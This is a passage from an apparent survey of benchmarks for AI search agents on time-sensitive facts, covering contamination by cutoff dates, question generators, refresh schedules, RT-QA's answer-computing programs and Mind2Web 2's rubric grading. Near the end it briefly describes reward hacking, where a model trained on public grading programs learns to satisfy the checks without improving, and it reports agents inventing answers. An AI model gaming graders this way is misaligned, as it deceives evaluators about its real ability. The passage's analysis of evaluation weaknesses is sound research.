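Choosing facts by date works only if testers know each model's cutoff. Four of the eight developers in BlindToChange don't report one, so Phukan and colleagues assumed January 2026, the latest date the others gave. Their test doesn't depend much on this assumption, because a model that recommends a dead person for a future job three times in a row probably doesn't know about the death, whatever its cutoff.

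*EvoBrowseComp* depends more on its chosen date, January 1, 2026. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.8 may well have learned some facts from early 2026. Without tools, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese, compared with 6.0% and 8.8% for Opus 4.6. Either newer knowledge or better guessing could explain the difference.

The date of a fact can also be misleading. Organisers usually announce a conference's location long before the event, and volunteers may not add it to Wikidata until later. A model could therefore have read that ICLR 2026 would be in Brazil before that fact appeared as a database change. News stories can also be partly predictable from earlier ones, as the CIA question shows.

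Developers also keep training their models after pretraining, the first and largest stage, and this later training can include newer text that the announced cutoff may not cover. Wu and colleagues call their test "strictly contamination-free" because its facts changed after each model's cutoff, but this label is accurate only if the model learned nothing later. LiveNewsBench includes over 600 questions about events from May to September 2025, which Zhang and colleagues published so that developers could train search agents on them. A model trained on these questions will know some facts from after its pretraining. The test questions are about later events, but they can still be easier for a model that knows how an ongoing story began.

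*NeoQA* (2025) extended RealTime QA's quizzes to September 2024 and, like Pęzik and colleagues, found a gradual decline in accuracy, although the later quizzes might have been harder. Testers can avoid relying on dates by running every model closed-book.

### Questions that suit the model that wrote them

A model tends to write questions that seem natural to it. The clearest sign of this is in BlindToChange, where Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the indirect requests, each of which was supposed to make a certain person the obvious choice. Without search, Gemini chose that person in all three attempts on 30% of the 10,390 requests about deaths. The other seven models did so on only 5% to 13%, so Gemini evidently differs from them in which person it picks as the obvious choice.

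This doesn't clearly help or hurt Gemini's score, because each model is tested only on requests where it chose the person consistently. But it means the models answered different requests. The 200 shared requests about deaths allow a fairer comparison, though they include only people whom Gemini and four other models all considered obvious.

There may be a similar effect in *EvoBrowseComp*. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the questions, and without tools it answered 6.3% of the English ones and 10.3% of the Chinese ones correctly. The newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, which should have more knowledge, got only 0.8% and 3.5%. Perhaps V3.2 is good at guessing answers that it would have chosen itself. It may also just guess more often. Kimi K2.6 scored exactly zero in English, which suggests that some models often declined to answer. The developers acknowledge that the questions may reflect V3.2's biases.

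GPT-5.1 wrote the questions in LiveNewsBench, but the results show no obvious advantage for GPT models. GPT-5.2 ranked behind three other companies' models in the shared setup. It had the highest score without search, but only by one point over Gemini 3 Pro.

Generated questions can also differ from what people would ask. The researchers showed GPT-5.1 an example of a good question, which was how much time passed between a company's post supporting a cryptocurrency and a statement by the Argentine president's office blaming the company (10 hours and 2 minutes). The question is easy to grade and takes several searches to answer, but very few people would want to know the answer. The researchers' instructions encourage questions like this, so a different generator wouldn't necessarily help.

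Testers could measure how the choice of generator affects scores by having several models write questions from the same events. If each model did unusually well on its own questions, testers could estimate that advantage and average it out. Using several generators would multiply the cost of generation, which is small for LiveNewsBench but considerable for *EvoBrowseComp*.

### How often to refresh, and which questions to retire

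Automatic generation is supposed to make it easy to replace old questions, but the tests have very different plans for doing so.

| Test | Planned refresh | What happens to older questions |
|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA | About 30 questions every Saturday | Submissions close after a week |
| AntiLeakBench | Whenever someone runs the program on a new copy of Wikidata | A new set replaces them for newer models |
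| LiveNewsBench | Every three months | They move from the test set to the validation and training sets as they age |
| *LiveSearchBench* | "Continually", with no stated interval | Each batch keeps its date |
| *EvoBrowseComp* | Once a year | The developers remove those that most leading models can answer without tools |
| BlindToChange | "Periodically", with no stated interval | No stated rule |

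These plans don't always last. RealTime QA has the most frequent schedule, but its dataset ends in January 2024, and *NeoQA* had to collect later quizzes from a web archive. Wu and colleagues had already noted that RealTime QA was barely being updated, and blamed the labour involved. The LiveNewsBench researchers promise to renew their human-reviewed questions for at least two years if there is enough interest. Braintrust (2026) used 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions to compare search tools in August. The first release had about 1,110, so there has probably been at least one update.

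Cost partly explains the different schedules. The first release of LiveNewsBench cost about $700, or 63 cents per question, not counting human review. *EvoBrowseComp* needed about 40,000 hours of GPU time, or 50 hours per question, which would cost $40,000 even at a dollar an hour. Its paper promotes low-cost, continuous renewal, but gives high cost and the scarcity of new facts as reasons for updating only once a year.

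A test of this kind can become outdated well within a year, because new facts can reach a released model in as little as three months. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, came out in April 2026 with a January 2026 cutoff. LiveNewsBench limits each test set to the most recent two months of events. This avoids having to judge what models know, but it discards many questions that would still have worked.

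*EvoBrowseComp*'s rule keeps more questions, but particular models will be able to answer some of them from memory. Suppose the developers check five models, and each can answer a random 20% of the questions from memory. The rule would remove only the roughly 6% of questions that at least three of the five could answer, and each model could still answer about 17% of the rest without searching. In practice, models tend to have learned the same facts, so the rule would remove more than 6%. Removing every question that any of the five could answer would be safer, but in this example it would leave only 33% of the test.

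The yearly check is also designed to find only memorised answers. Models take it without web access, so it won't reveal that someone has posted the answer key online. It won't find outdated answers either. If a fact changes, models will have trouble matching the old key, so the question will look difficult and stay in the test. The developers would have to look up each remaining answer again to catch this.

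## Questions whose answers are computed at the moment of testing

Testers can update the answers to old questions instead of replacing the questions. This suits time-varying questions, such as what visitors can see at the imaginary museum today.

### Updates by hand, by query and by page revision

At first people did this by hand. In *FreshLLMs* (2023), Vu, Iyyer and colleagues introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions labelled by how quickly their answers change. Each question has a date for its next review. To keep the updating manageable, the researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. The project's GitHub page lists 35 versions between late February and late October 2024, about one a week.

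*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) uses database queries instead of people to update its answers. Each of its 6,172 questions, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo currently plays for, comes with a Wikidata query that can be rerun to get the latest answer. *DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) takes its answers from Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside an article. The right answer for any date is the value in the last revision before that date, so a tester can ask for LeBron James's career points as of January 31, 2025. A program adds about 3,000 questions a week.

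Queries and revisions are easy to rerun, but they cover only what volunteers have entered, which is unlikely to include tomorrow's concerts or yesterday's temperature. Some newer tests therefore use specialist data. *LiveSearch* refreshes its financial answers from professional databases. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) recomputes each answer from a live data system while the agent works on the same question, without ever storing the answer.

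### A program for every question

RT-QA, which Zhou and colleagues published in April 2026, takes its answers from ordinary websites. Each item is a question paired with a short Python program. If w is the program and t is the moment when the tester runs it, the right answer at that moment is

a_t = Exec(w, t)

where Exec means running the program. The program first turns words such as "tomorrow" or "the past three days" into calendar dates, using the computer's clock. It then loads a particular web page in a real browser with no visible window, so that the page's scripts run as they would for a visitor. Finally, it finds the relevant elements in the page's structure and extracts the answer, doing any arithmetic the question needs.

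The earlier question about tomorrow's performances at Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts is an example. On October 31, 2025, the program added one day to the date, opened the venue's calendar and searched the links for November 1. It found nothing, but a day later the same code listed a concert by the Staatskapelle Dresden, a dance drama and a play. The paper gives November 1 as the date in the second answer too, probably a mistake for November 2, since the code calculates the date itself.

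The example also shows how such a program could fail unnoticed. November 1 was a Saturday, when a large venue would normally have something scheduled. If the calendar shows one month at a time, a program that opens it on the last day of October may not see any dates in November. The code would then report no performances, as it would if the venue were closed. The published code omits some lines, which may handle this case. The code also accepts any link whose text contains a date in the form "11.2", which would wrongly match "11.20" if the website writes dates this way.

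### How an agent writes and repairs the programs

Writing and maintaining one of these programs by hand takes about four hours, according to Zhou and colleagues, so they gave most of the work to an agent based on Claude 4.5. People chose websites that change often, in 12 areas including finance, weather, sport and public safety. The agent received the address of a page, examined the page's structure, proposed a question, and wrote and ran a program to answer it. It then compared the program's answer with a screenshot of the page. Its instructions banned fixed dates, fallback answers and code that hides errors, so that a broken program would stop instead of returning an invented answer.

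The agent produced a program in 71% of its attempts, and 96.3% of those programs passed a manual check, so about two attempts in three succeeded. Reviewers checked that each question was clear and that its program consistently found the right information. Each question took about three minutes of human time and around 160,000 tokens of model use. At that rate, 320 questions take 16 hours of human time instead of 1,280. However, three minutes is hardly enough to test how a program behaves at the end of a month or on a day with no events.

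People then wrote harder versions of some questions. One direct question asks for Beijing's average temperature over the past three days. The one-hop version replaces "Beijing" with the host city of a named business summit, so the agent has to identify the city first. The multi-hop version gives only the summit's theme. The same program supplies the answer to all three. The paper lists 154 direct, 109 one-hop and 59 multi-hop questions, which add up to 322, but it gives the total as 320.

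When a change to a website made a program crash, return nothing or give an obviously invalid answer, a second agent examined the page and rewrote the code. About 5% of the programs needed this during the six-day main evaluation, and the agent got all of them running again. If 5% broke every six days, only about 4% would last a year without a repair. The true breakage rate may well be lower, since some of these programs had probably broken in the weeks before the evaluation began.

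A program that keeps running after a redesign but reads the wrong number is more worrying, because nothing triggers a repair if the number is plausible.

### Scores in January 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models from January 10 to 15, 2026. All the agents had the same search tool and page reader, and a prompt that stated the current date and time. The programs ran at the same time as the agents, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers matched. Its judgments agreed with those of human graders on at least 108 of 109 answers in each of three trials. The table shows average accuracy over the six days.

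| Model | Direct | One-hop | Multi-hop | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 53.7 | 46.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.9 | 41.9 | 46.9 | 45.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 44.3 | 39.2 | 46.9 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 43.0 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.0 | 26.9 | 31.9 | 30.7 |

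ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the best average, 46.5%. Its lead of 1.3 points over GLM-4.7 is too small to mean much with about 320 questions. Claude 4.5, which wrote the programs, came third, so it did not obviously benefit from writing them. DeepSeek V3.2 came seventh here but had the highest score in the shared setup that Zhang and colleagues used for LiveNewsBench. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best agents of December 2026 perform.

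Some of the difficulty probably came from the agents' tools. The programs used a full browser, while the agents used a page reader and then a filter that kept only what seemed relevant to the current step. In two of the six runs that Zhou and colleagues publish in full, the reader failed to open a page the agent had requested. Researchers could measure this by giving the agents the address of the page that the program reads. If the agents still missed a question, the problem would be in opening or reading the page rather than finding it.

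### Why the agents failed

The researchers sorted more than 7,000 failed runs by cause, roughly three-quarters of the about 9,200 failures that the scores imply.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Relying on search-result excerpts without opening the page | 20% |
| Reading only part of a page, such as the top of a list | 15% |
| Choosing a poor source, such as a blog over an official website | 10% |
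| Mishandling dates | 20% |
| Making up an answer | 15% |
| Errors in logic or arithmetic | 10% |

These add up to 90%. The paper's text doesn't name the rest or explain who or what sorted the failures. Some failures must have had more than one cause. For example, if an agent reads only an excerpt and then makes up the missing figure, the failure could go in either of two categories.

Zhou and colleagues call the first cause lazy retrieval. In one of their published runs, for example, an agent was asked which team in a basketball league had scored the most points in a game over the past three days. The agent searched for each day's scores, read the excerpts and chose the Orlando Magic, with 128 points. It never opened a page, and missed a game in which the Charlotte Hornets scored 150. Another agent also opened no pages but answered the direct version of the same question correctly, because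 the Hornets' score happened to appear in an excerpt.

Counting failures doesn't show how much relying on excerpts lowers accuracy, because it leaves out the times when an excerpt was enough. Cheng and Dou have better evidence, because they gave Qwen2.5-72B the same search results in two forms. The model answered 28.6% of their questions correctly from excerpts and 49.2% from the full text of the pages. An excerpt may leave out the relevant line or come from a copy that the search engine stored before the page last changed.

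For news, excerpts seem to work better. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 answered 72.5% of LiveNewsBench questions correctly while opening an average of only 0.6 pages per question. A news report usually stays the same after publication, so an old copy works just as well.

### Do agents lose track of the date?

Instructions about time made a big difference to at least one model. With the prompt that came with the original agent software, Qwen3-235B got 16.0% of RT-QA's questions right. Zhou and colleagues then changed the prompt in three steps:

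- Stressing that the task was about current information raised accuracy to 24.6%.
- Telling the model to note the current time, and to work out which dates words like "yesterday" meant, raised it to 28.2%.
- Telling it to keep past dates found in search results separate from today's date raised it to 30.6%.

The total gain of 14.6 points is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the main results. The last step added only 2.4 points, and this could easily be chance because the same model's score varied by more than that from day to day. Qwen was the weakest of the eight models, so the others might gain less.

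That last instruction targets an error the researchers call temporal confusion, in which an agent finds the date of a past event and then treats it as the current date. In their example, a question mentions an institute that opened in a certain city on October 28, 2025, and asks which exhibitions start at that city's museum this month. On January 14, 2026, an agent worked out that the city was Shenzhen but then looked for exhibitions starting in October 2025. The question's wording may have contributed to the error, since "this month" comes straight after a date in October.

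Zhou and colleagues found that all eight models scored higher on multi-hop questions than on one-hop ones, by 4.8 points on average, although the extra steps should make questions harder. They suggest that complicated questions make agents plan more carefully, so the agents are less prone to temporal confusion, or mixing up dates.

A simpler possible explanation is that the multi-hop questions started from easier direct questions. There are only 59 multi-hop questions, and if many relied on pages that are easy to find, all eight models would have benefited. The researchers could check this without rerunning any model by comparing one-hop and multi-hop scores only for the direct questions that have both versions.

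In a different check, they added a strict instruction to give the current time priority over any date found while searching. The table shows the results next to two earlier runs.

| Date | Strict time instruction | One-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | No | 33.0 | 39.0 |
| January 15 | No | 40.2 | 44.1 |
| January 20 | Yes | 40.4 | 37.3 |

The paper treats this as confirmation, because the one-hop score was now higher than the multi-hop score. But the one-hop score had already risen by 7.2 points between January 10 and 15 without the new instruction, and it was only 0.2 points higher with the instruction. The order reversed because the multi-hop score fell. The percentages fit a single model that got 26 of the 59 multi-hop questions right on January 15 and 22 on January 20, so the reversal depends on about four questions.

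Also, no run on January 20 omitted the instruction, so we can't tell what the scores would have been without it that day. Running both prompts at the same moment, several times each, would be a much better test, because the web pages and the right answers would be the same for both.

The published runs don't fit the explanation particularly well either. The agent that missed the Hornets' game was answering a one-hop question, and it had worked out the right three days. An agent did make a mistake about dates on a multi-hop question about a lottery. It got the day of the week wrong, decided that Sunday's draw was still to come, and gave the previous Thursday's numbers. Agents answered the direct and one-hop versions of the lottery question correctly. These six runs are only illustrations, and a larger sample might look different.

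The time-instruction experiment doesn't show that temporal confusion caused the 4.8-point gap, though mistakes about dates could be common enough to explain it. They caused 20% of the agents' failures overall. If they caused the same share of failures on one-hop questions, avoiding them would raise the average one-hop score by up to 13 points.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found the opposite error: web search tended to bring up the current version of a law even when the question was about an earlier one. An instruction to always favour the present could make this worse.

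Being precise about dates can also reduce accuracy. When Cheng and Dou added the required date to each search query, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 41.6%. Ranking pages by the date of their last change also lowered accuracy, perhaps because a page can change for reasons unrelated to the fact being sought. Some date failures in RT-QA look similar because agents searched for an exact date and missed pages that used relative terms such as "today".

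### When an old answer still scores

An agent can also give an old answer, from memory or from an old page, and still be right. Suppose an answer changes at random moments, r times a year on average. The probability that an answer from t years ago is still right is about

exp(−rt)

This follows from dividing the t years into n short periods. The chance of a change in any one period is about rt/n, so the chance of no change in all n periods is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rt) as n grows. The table gives some examples.

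| How often the answer changes | r | Still right after a month | Still right after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 0.1 | 99% | 90% |
| Once a year | 1 | 92% | 37% |
| Once a month | 12 | 37% | Almost never |
| Once a day | 365 | Almost never | Almost never |

If the agent once knew every answer, its expected test score from old answers is the average of these probabilities over all the questions. Slow-changing questions can account for most of that score. If half the questions change once in ten years and the other half change daily, year-old answers will still be correct for 45% of the questions.

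FreshQA has this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on it without internet access, and the models scored between 55% and 74%. Those scores include questions whose answers never change and questions with a false premise that the model has to point out. On the questions that Vu and colleagues label fast-changing, whose answers typically change within a year or less, the models still scored between 34% and 47%. If those answers changed once a year, the formula would give the same scores for knowledge that was 9 to 13 months old. This is only a rough comparison, since the models won't have known every answer and could have worked out or guessed some of the others.

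Most facts in PAT-Questions also tend to change slowly, every six months or less often. Meem and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 search results from January 2024 and graded its answers against two keys, one for December 2023 and one for December 2021. Its scores with the two keys were almost the same. On single-step questions it scored 15.5% with the new key and 14.8% with the old one, and on two-step questions it scored 7.6% with the new key and 7.9% with the old one. Some of the answers hadn't changed between the two dates, and GPT-3.5 may also have given some outdated answers that matched the old key.

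A model can score higher on such a test without getting better at finding current information. When Meem and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason step by step, without searching, its accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.3% to 16.0%. The improvement came on questions whose answers had not changed over the previous year.

Memory should be nearly useless on RT-QA, whose answers change daily, weekly or monthly. Even an answer that changes once a month on average has only a 0.25% chance of lasting six months. But the formula leaves out some ways of being right by luck, such as when an old answer becomes right again. Vu and colleagues give the example of *Succession*, the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series when they wrote in 2023. It had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could have given the right answer.

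Answers are even easier to guess when there are few possibilities. If a venue has performances on nine days out of ten, an agent that always says yes when asked whether there is one that day will be right 90% of the time, unless it also has to name the performances. A closed-book run would show how much such guesses add to RT-QA scores, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one.

The formula is also inaccurate for changes that follow a schedule. If the imaginary museum replaces its main exhibition every 26 weeks, a 26-week-old answer is always wrong, but the formula gives it a 37% chance of being right.

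For fast-changing questions, outdated web pages are a bigger risk than a model's outdated training data. If an answer changes once a day on average, a day-old page has a 37% chance of being right. In DailyQA, Cheng and Dou found that four models answered 25% to 30% of questions correctly when the answer kept changing, and 68% to 69% when it had settled after the first week. Outdated pages probably explain much of this gap, but some of it may come from the subject matter, because frequently changing answers are common in sport.

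A model's outdated knowledge can also add to the problem of outdated pages. Kasai and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to give outdated answers when the retrieved pages didn't contain enough information. Correct answers can also become wrong within a month. When *EverydayBench* (2026) regraded the same saved answers against live web pages after 30 days, the average score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4%.

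### When the source page is wrong

A program copies whatever is on the page, so mistakes on the page become mistakes in the answer key. Meem and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata can lag behind events, and Cheng and Dou acknowledge that recent Wikipedia edits may contain unverified information. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that finds the right answer on an official website is marked wrong. RT-QA reduces this risk by using authoritative websites, such as those of stock exchanges and China's statistics bureau. But each program relies on a single website, so no second source would reveal a mistake there.

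Two sources can also disagree without either being wrong. Some search results dated the Hornets' 150-point game January 10 and others January 11, presumably because an evening game in the United States takes place the next morning in China. An agent asked on January 13 about the past three days would include the game under either date. On January 14, it would include the game only if it used Chinese dates, so agents using different dates could name different teams.

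RT-QA seems to follow Beijing time. One version of the basketball question gives October 28 as the date of a Lakers game that a player's game log lists under October 27. But the question doesn't specify a time zone. Adding one would fix this.

Answers such as share prices or weather warnings can also change during a run, which may take several minutes. Testers could run the program before and after the agent works on the question. If the results differ, they could accept either one or drop the question for that day.

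*LiveSearch* takes its answers from professional data, while the agents search the ordinary web. A public page may round a figure or define it differently, so the question must be worded very precisely.

Mistakes in a computed answer key are harder to find than mistakes in a fixed one, because the page a computed answer came from may have changed by the next morning, while a fixed answer can still be looked up years later. Saving a snapshot of the page with every answer would let people check disputed answers. Testers could also have a second program read a different website and flag any disagreement, although this wouldn't help if both websites took their data from the same source.

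Zhou and colleagues had people check the judge's decisions, but this only showed that the judge compared answers with the key correctly. To find mistakes in the key itself, people would have to look up a random sample of its answers on the day of the test. Checking 50 answers at three minutes each would take two and a half hours. If all 50 were right, the error rate for the whole key would very probably be below 6%.

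## Grading long answers that change with the web

A program can compute an answer key when a question has one right answer at any given moment, but many everyday requests have thousands of right answers. Suppose someone wants five pieces of white furniture from IKEA for between $200 and $600 in total. Nobody could write down every acceptable shopping list, because there are too many and they change whenever IKEA changes a price or drops a product. But anyone can check a given list by opening the five product pages, checking the colours, and adding up the prices.

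*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks whose answers are hard to find but easier to check. BrowseComp's questions are also like this, but each has a single short answer. The 130 tasks in Mind2Web 2 include shopping lists, travel plans and surveys of research, and many have no fixed answer. People who tried 30 of them took 18 minutes and opened 110 web pages per task on average. The researchers and their helpers spent at least 1,000 hours writing the tasks and the programs that grade the answers.

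The test leaves out some tasks that this kind of checking can't handle, such as finding the cheapest desk, because a page with one desk's price doesn't show whether another desk costs less. Tasks could use words like "cheapest" and "list all" only where a fixed page or a known answer could confirm the result. The test also excludes answers that change constantly, such as exchange rates, so it covers prices that change over days or weeks better than ones that change by the minute.

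### A tree of yes-or-no checks

Each task has a rubric, which is a tree of criteria. The leaves, at the ends of the branches, are yes-or-no checks, such as whether the desk is white. Every other node gets its score from the nodes directly below it, its children. The top node's score is the score for the whole answer. The average tree has 50 nodes, including 34 leaves, and the largest has 603.

A node is either critical or non-critical. If a critical node scores less than 1, its parent scores zero, however well the other children did. Non-critical nodes allow partial credit. For a node v, let K(v) be its critical children and N(v) its non-critical children. The score s(v) is

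- 0, if any node in K(v) scores less than 1;
- the average score of the nodes in N(v), if every node in K(v) scores 1 and N(v) isn't empty;
- 1, if v has only critical children and they all score 1.

When a critical node has non-critical siblings, it can lower the score but not raise it. For example, staying within a furniture budget earns no credit by itself, because the user would still have no furniture.

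A smaller version of the request might cover a bed frame, a desk and a wardrobe. The top node has one critical child, which checks that the total price is between $200 and $600, and three non-critical children, one for each piece of furniture. Each piece has three critical checks: it comes from IKEA, it is white, and its price matches the linked page.

An agent suggests a white bed frame, a black desk and a white wardrobe for $334 in total, with correct prices. The bed frame and the wardrobe each score 1. The desk passes two of its three checks but scores 0, because its colour is critical. The total is within the budget, so the whole answer scores

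(1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67

Now suppose the agent picks a more expensive white wardrobe, which brings the total to $640. The answer fails the budget check and scores 0 overall, although two of the three pieces are still what the user wanted.

These answers would score much higher under the formula in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer test of web agents. It measures partial progress as the share of all checks that an agent passes, and counts a check as failed if it depends on another that failed. If none of the ten checks in the furniture example depended on another, the first answer would score 0.9 and the second 0.8. Partial scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare, but full success requires passing every check in both tests.

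Mind2Web 2 also has sequential nodes, for tasks where one step depends on another. If the user wants a certain paper and the email address of its first author, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

Gou and colleagues report two results for each agent. Partial completion is the average score of the top node, and the success rate is the share of answers that score exactly 1.

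### Checking an answer against its own links

Each task has its own Python grading program, which uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for two jobs. The first is to extract the facts that the rubric needs, such as the desk's name, colour, price and link. Under its instructions, the model must copy only what the answer contains and leave a field empty if the answer doesn't have it. It may not supply a missing link, even an obvious one.

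The second job is verification. Some checks need only the answer, such as whether the total is within the budget. For others, the model receives a claim ("this desk costs $59.99") with the text and a screenshot of the linked page, and decides whether the page supports the claim. If the page doesn't open or is unrelated to the claim, the check fails. If the agent gave several links for a claim, one supporting page is enough.

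The rubrics make these source checks critical wherever a user could reasonably expect a link, so an agent that gives the right price with a broken link gets no credit for that item. This rule lowered the scores of Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent, which sometimes visited the right page but gave the wrong URL. In one task about fellowships, its link differed from the real one by a few words. A low score can therefore reflect citation errors as well as poor searching.

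The checks also depend on the linked pages being right. If an agent cites a travel blog that gives last year's hotel price, the check can pass because the blog supports the claim, even though the price is out of date. A rubric can prevent this by requiring a link to the hotel's own website, much as the furniture rubric requires products from IKEA. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't assess whether sources are truthful.

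Writing such a program by hand would take a long time, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft each one, run it and correct its mistakes. People then reviewed the programs twice. The second review used real answers from six agents, which revealed cases the drafts had handled badly.

### If a page changes before grading

Suppose an agent correctly reports that a desk costs $59.99, and IKEA raises the price to $64.99 before anyone grades the answer. A judge that opened the live page would mark the agent wrong. To avoid this, Gou and colleagues had a program visit every link in the answers before grading and save each page's text and a screenshot. The judge then read the saved copy. When a website blocked the program, a person saved the page by hand.

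The program can save a page only after the agent has finished, so the paper slightly overstates the match when it describes the saved pages as showing the web exactly as it was when the agents answered. Prices can change during the delay, and the paper doesn't report how long it was. For shopping tasks, an hour would rarely matter, but several weeks often would.

The software page for *Mind2Web 2* (Ohio State University NLP Group, 2025) recommends that developers save the web pages themselves and submit them with their answers. Developers can also submit only the answers and let the group save the pages later, but then the saved pages are more likely to differ from what the agent saw. A tester could record the delay between each answer and its saved page, and exclude price checks where the delay was too long.

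Saving pages can fail too, because login screens and CAPTCHAs often get saved instead of the real page. The group provides a tool that finds these copies and helps people replace them. *ScholarGym* (2026), which argues for more controlled tests, cites earlier work on research agents in which blocked pages and timeouts often caused failures that had little to do with the models.

### An audit of 720 checks

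To check the judge's reliability, the researchers sampled 15 tasks and took two answers to each from different agents. A human evaluator who knew the tasks but hadn't helped build the graders made the same 720 yes-or-no decisions as the judge. The two disagreed on 35 of them. The evaluator then reviewed the disagreements with a developer of the graders, and they concluded that the evaluator had been wrong on 27.

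Of the other eight, three were errors of judgment by the model. Four happened because the saved copy of a page didn't include evidence that a visitor has to click to see. In the last case, an answer cited two sources with different years, and the researchers did not count this as an error by the judge. That leaves seven errors in 720 checks, or an accuracy of 99.03%.

This is a good result, but it measures single checks, and an agent must pass all the checks on an answer for full success. The 30 answers had an average of 24 checks each. The seven errors affected between 3% of the answers, if they were all in one answer, and 23%, if each was in a different answer. Four of them had the same cause, so some may well have occurred in the same answer. The researchers could settle this by reporting how many of the 30 answers would have changed between success and failure.

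The audit also couldn't find mistakes that the person and the judge both made, because the developer looked only at their disagreements. The developer had worked on the graders, so an outsider might have sided with the judge less often. But even if the person had been right in all 35 cases, the judge would still have been right on 95% of the checks.

The sample excluded answers that had failed completely. It covered 15 of the 130 tasks, with answers from agents from the first half of 2025. The extraction step may handle newer agents' answer formats less well. The same person also reviewed the 15 rubrics and agreed with all of them, but had small reservations about partial credit in two.

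### Scores in 2025

Gou and colleagues collected answers from ten systems between April and June 2025, running each system three times on 120 of the tasks. For the human figures, three people attempted each of 30 tasks chosen at random from those 120. The table gives results for six systems and for people, in percent except for time.

| | Partial completion | Success rate | Success in at least one of three attempts | Minutes per task |
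|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 54 | 28 | 40 | 8.4 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 52 | 27 | 40 | 5.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 45 | 18 | 30 | 7.4 |
| Claude Research | 32 | 10 | 19 | 7.4 |
| OpenAI Operator | 26 | 10 | 17 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT Search | 26 | 6 | 11 | Under 1 |
| People (30 tasks) | 79 | 54 | 83 | 18.4 |

OpenAI Deep Research had the highest score, but its one-point lead over Grok DeeperSearch is too small to be meaningful with 120 tasks. The researchers report that the best system reached 50% to 70% of human performance in less than half the time. The 50% to 70% range follows from the table (28 is 52% of 54, and 54 is 68% of 79), but the human success rate comes from only 30 tasks, so its standard error is up to 9 points.

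People got 54% of the answers fully right. Their most common error was overlooking one of the conditions. For example, one person listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. But they made different mistakes from each other, so at least one of the three people succeeded on 83% of the tasks. The agents gained less from having three attempts.

Writing more didn't help much. Gemini Deep Research wrote 3,357 words per answer, six times as many as OpenAI Deep Research, but scored lower. Longer searches seem to have been more useful. xAI's DeeperSearch took about twice as long as its DeepSearch and succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 18% for DeepSearch.

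### Do agents do worse when answers change?

The researchers identified 57 tasks as explicitly time-varying because the tasks mention relative dates or need information that changes often, such as prices. Most systems had lower partial completion on these tasks than on the others, but Operator and the human participants did about as well or better.

The researchers think this is because Operator and people could use live websites. To see whether a hotel has a room on a certain night, someone has to enter the date on a booking site, and a search engine won't have stored the result. An agent without a browser may then give an old answer or make one up.

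This explanation makes sense, and the human results are some evidence that the time-varying tasks weren't harder overall. But if the 30 tasks that people tried had the usual mix, only about 13 of them were time-varying. Time-varying tasks could also favor a browser for other reasons, such as needing a website's filters. Any delay in saving pages would also lower scores on these tasks, although it should have affected people's answers too. Running the same agent with and without a browser on all the tasks would test the explanation better.

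A browser alone wasn't enough, since Operator's partial completion across all tasks was less than half that of OpenAI Deep Research. Operator had to click through websites one page at a time and keep track of long, cluttered records of what it had seen.

These systems are now old, and newer results are scarce. OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2 Overview*, the official website, has a leaderboard and invites developers to submit answers. Wizwand's *Web Navigation on Mind2Web 2* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores from May 2026. A model called Quest-35B leads with 30.7, ahead of OpenAI Deep Research with 28. The 28 matches the success rate from 2025, so it is probably the old result. Quest-35B's lead is about three tasks out of 120. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published scores for the leading agents of this autumn, so the test provides little evidence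 of how they compare with people.

### A private test set that became public

Mind2Web 2 originally had 10 public tasks, with grading programs that anyone could download, and 120 "private" tasks. Developers could read the private tasks because they needed them to run their agents. The group behind the benchmark kept only the grading programs for those tasks private, and developers submitted their agents' answers for grading.

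Gou and colleagues had two reasons for this. One was contamination. The other was that a developer could use the grading programs to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The model could then learn to satisfy these particular checks without getting much better at research.

On October 23, 2025, four months after the first release, Gou and colleagues published the grading programs for all 130 tasks to make the test easier to use. Developers can now grade their own agents without sending anything to the group, but nothing prevents them from training on these programs. Downloading the dataset from Hugging Face only requires sharing contact details.

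Publishing a rubric reveals less than publishing an answer key. If a user asks for a white desk, an agent learns nothing new from a criterion that the desk must be white. However, the design rules let a small part of the criteria use fixed reference answers or fixed pages that contain the answers, and for those criteria the grading program does reveal the answer. When the graders were hidden, they also provided a check on developers' own claims. A developer who now reports a score may have run the graders many times while building the agent and kept the version that scored best.

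On the same day, the researchers replaced the fixed time periods in several tasks with relative ones, so these tasks no longer become outdated in the way that fixed-period questions do. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from slightly different tests.

### Research reports with the current date filled in

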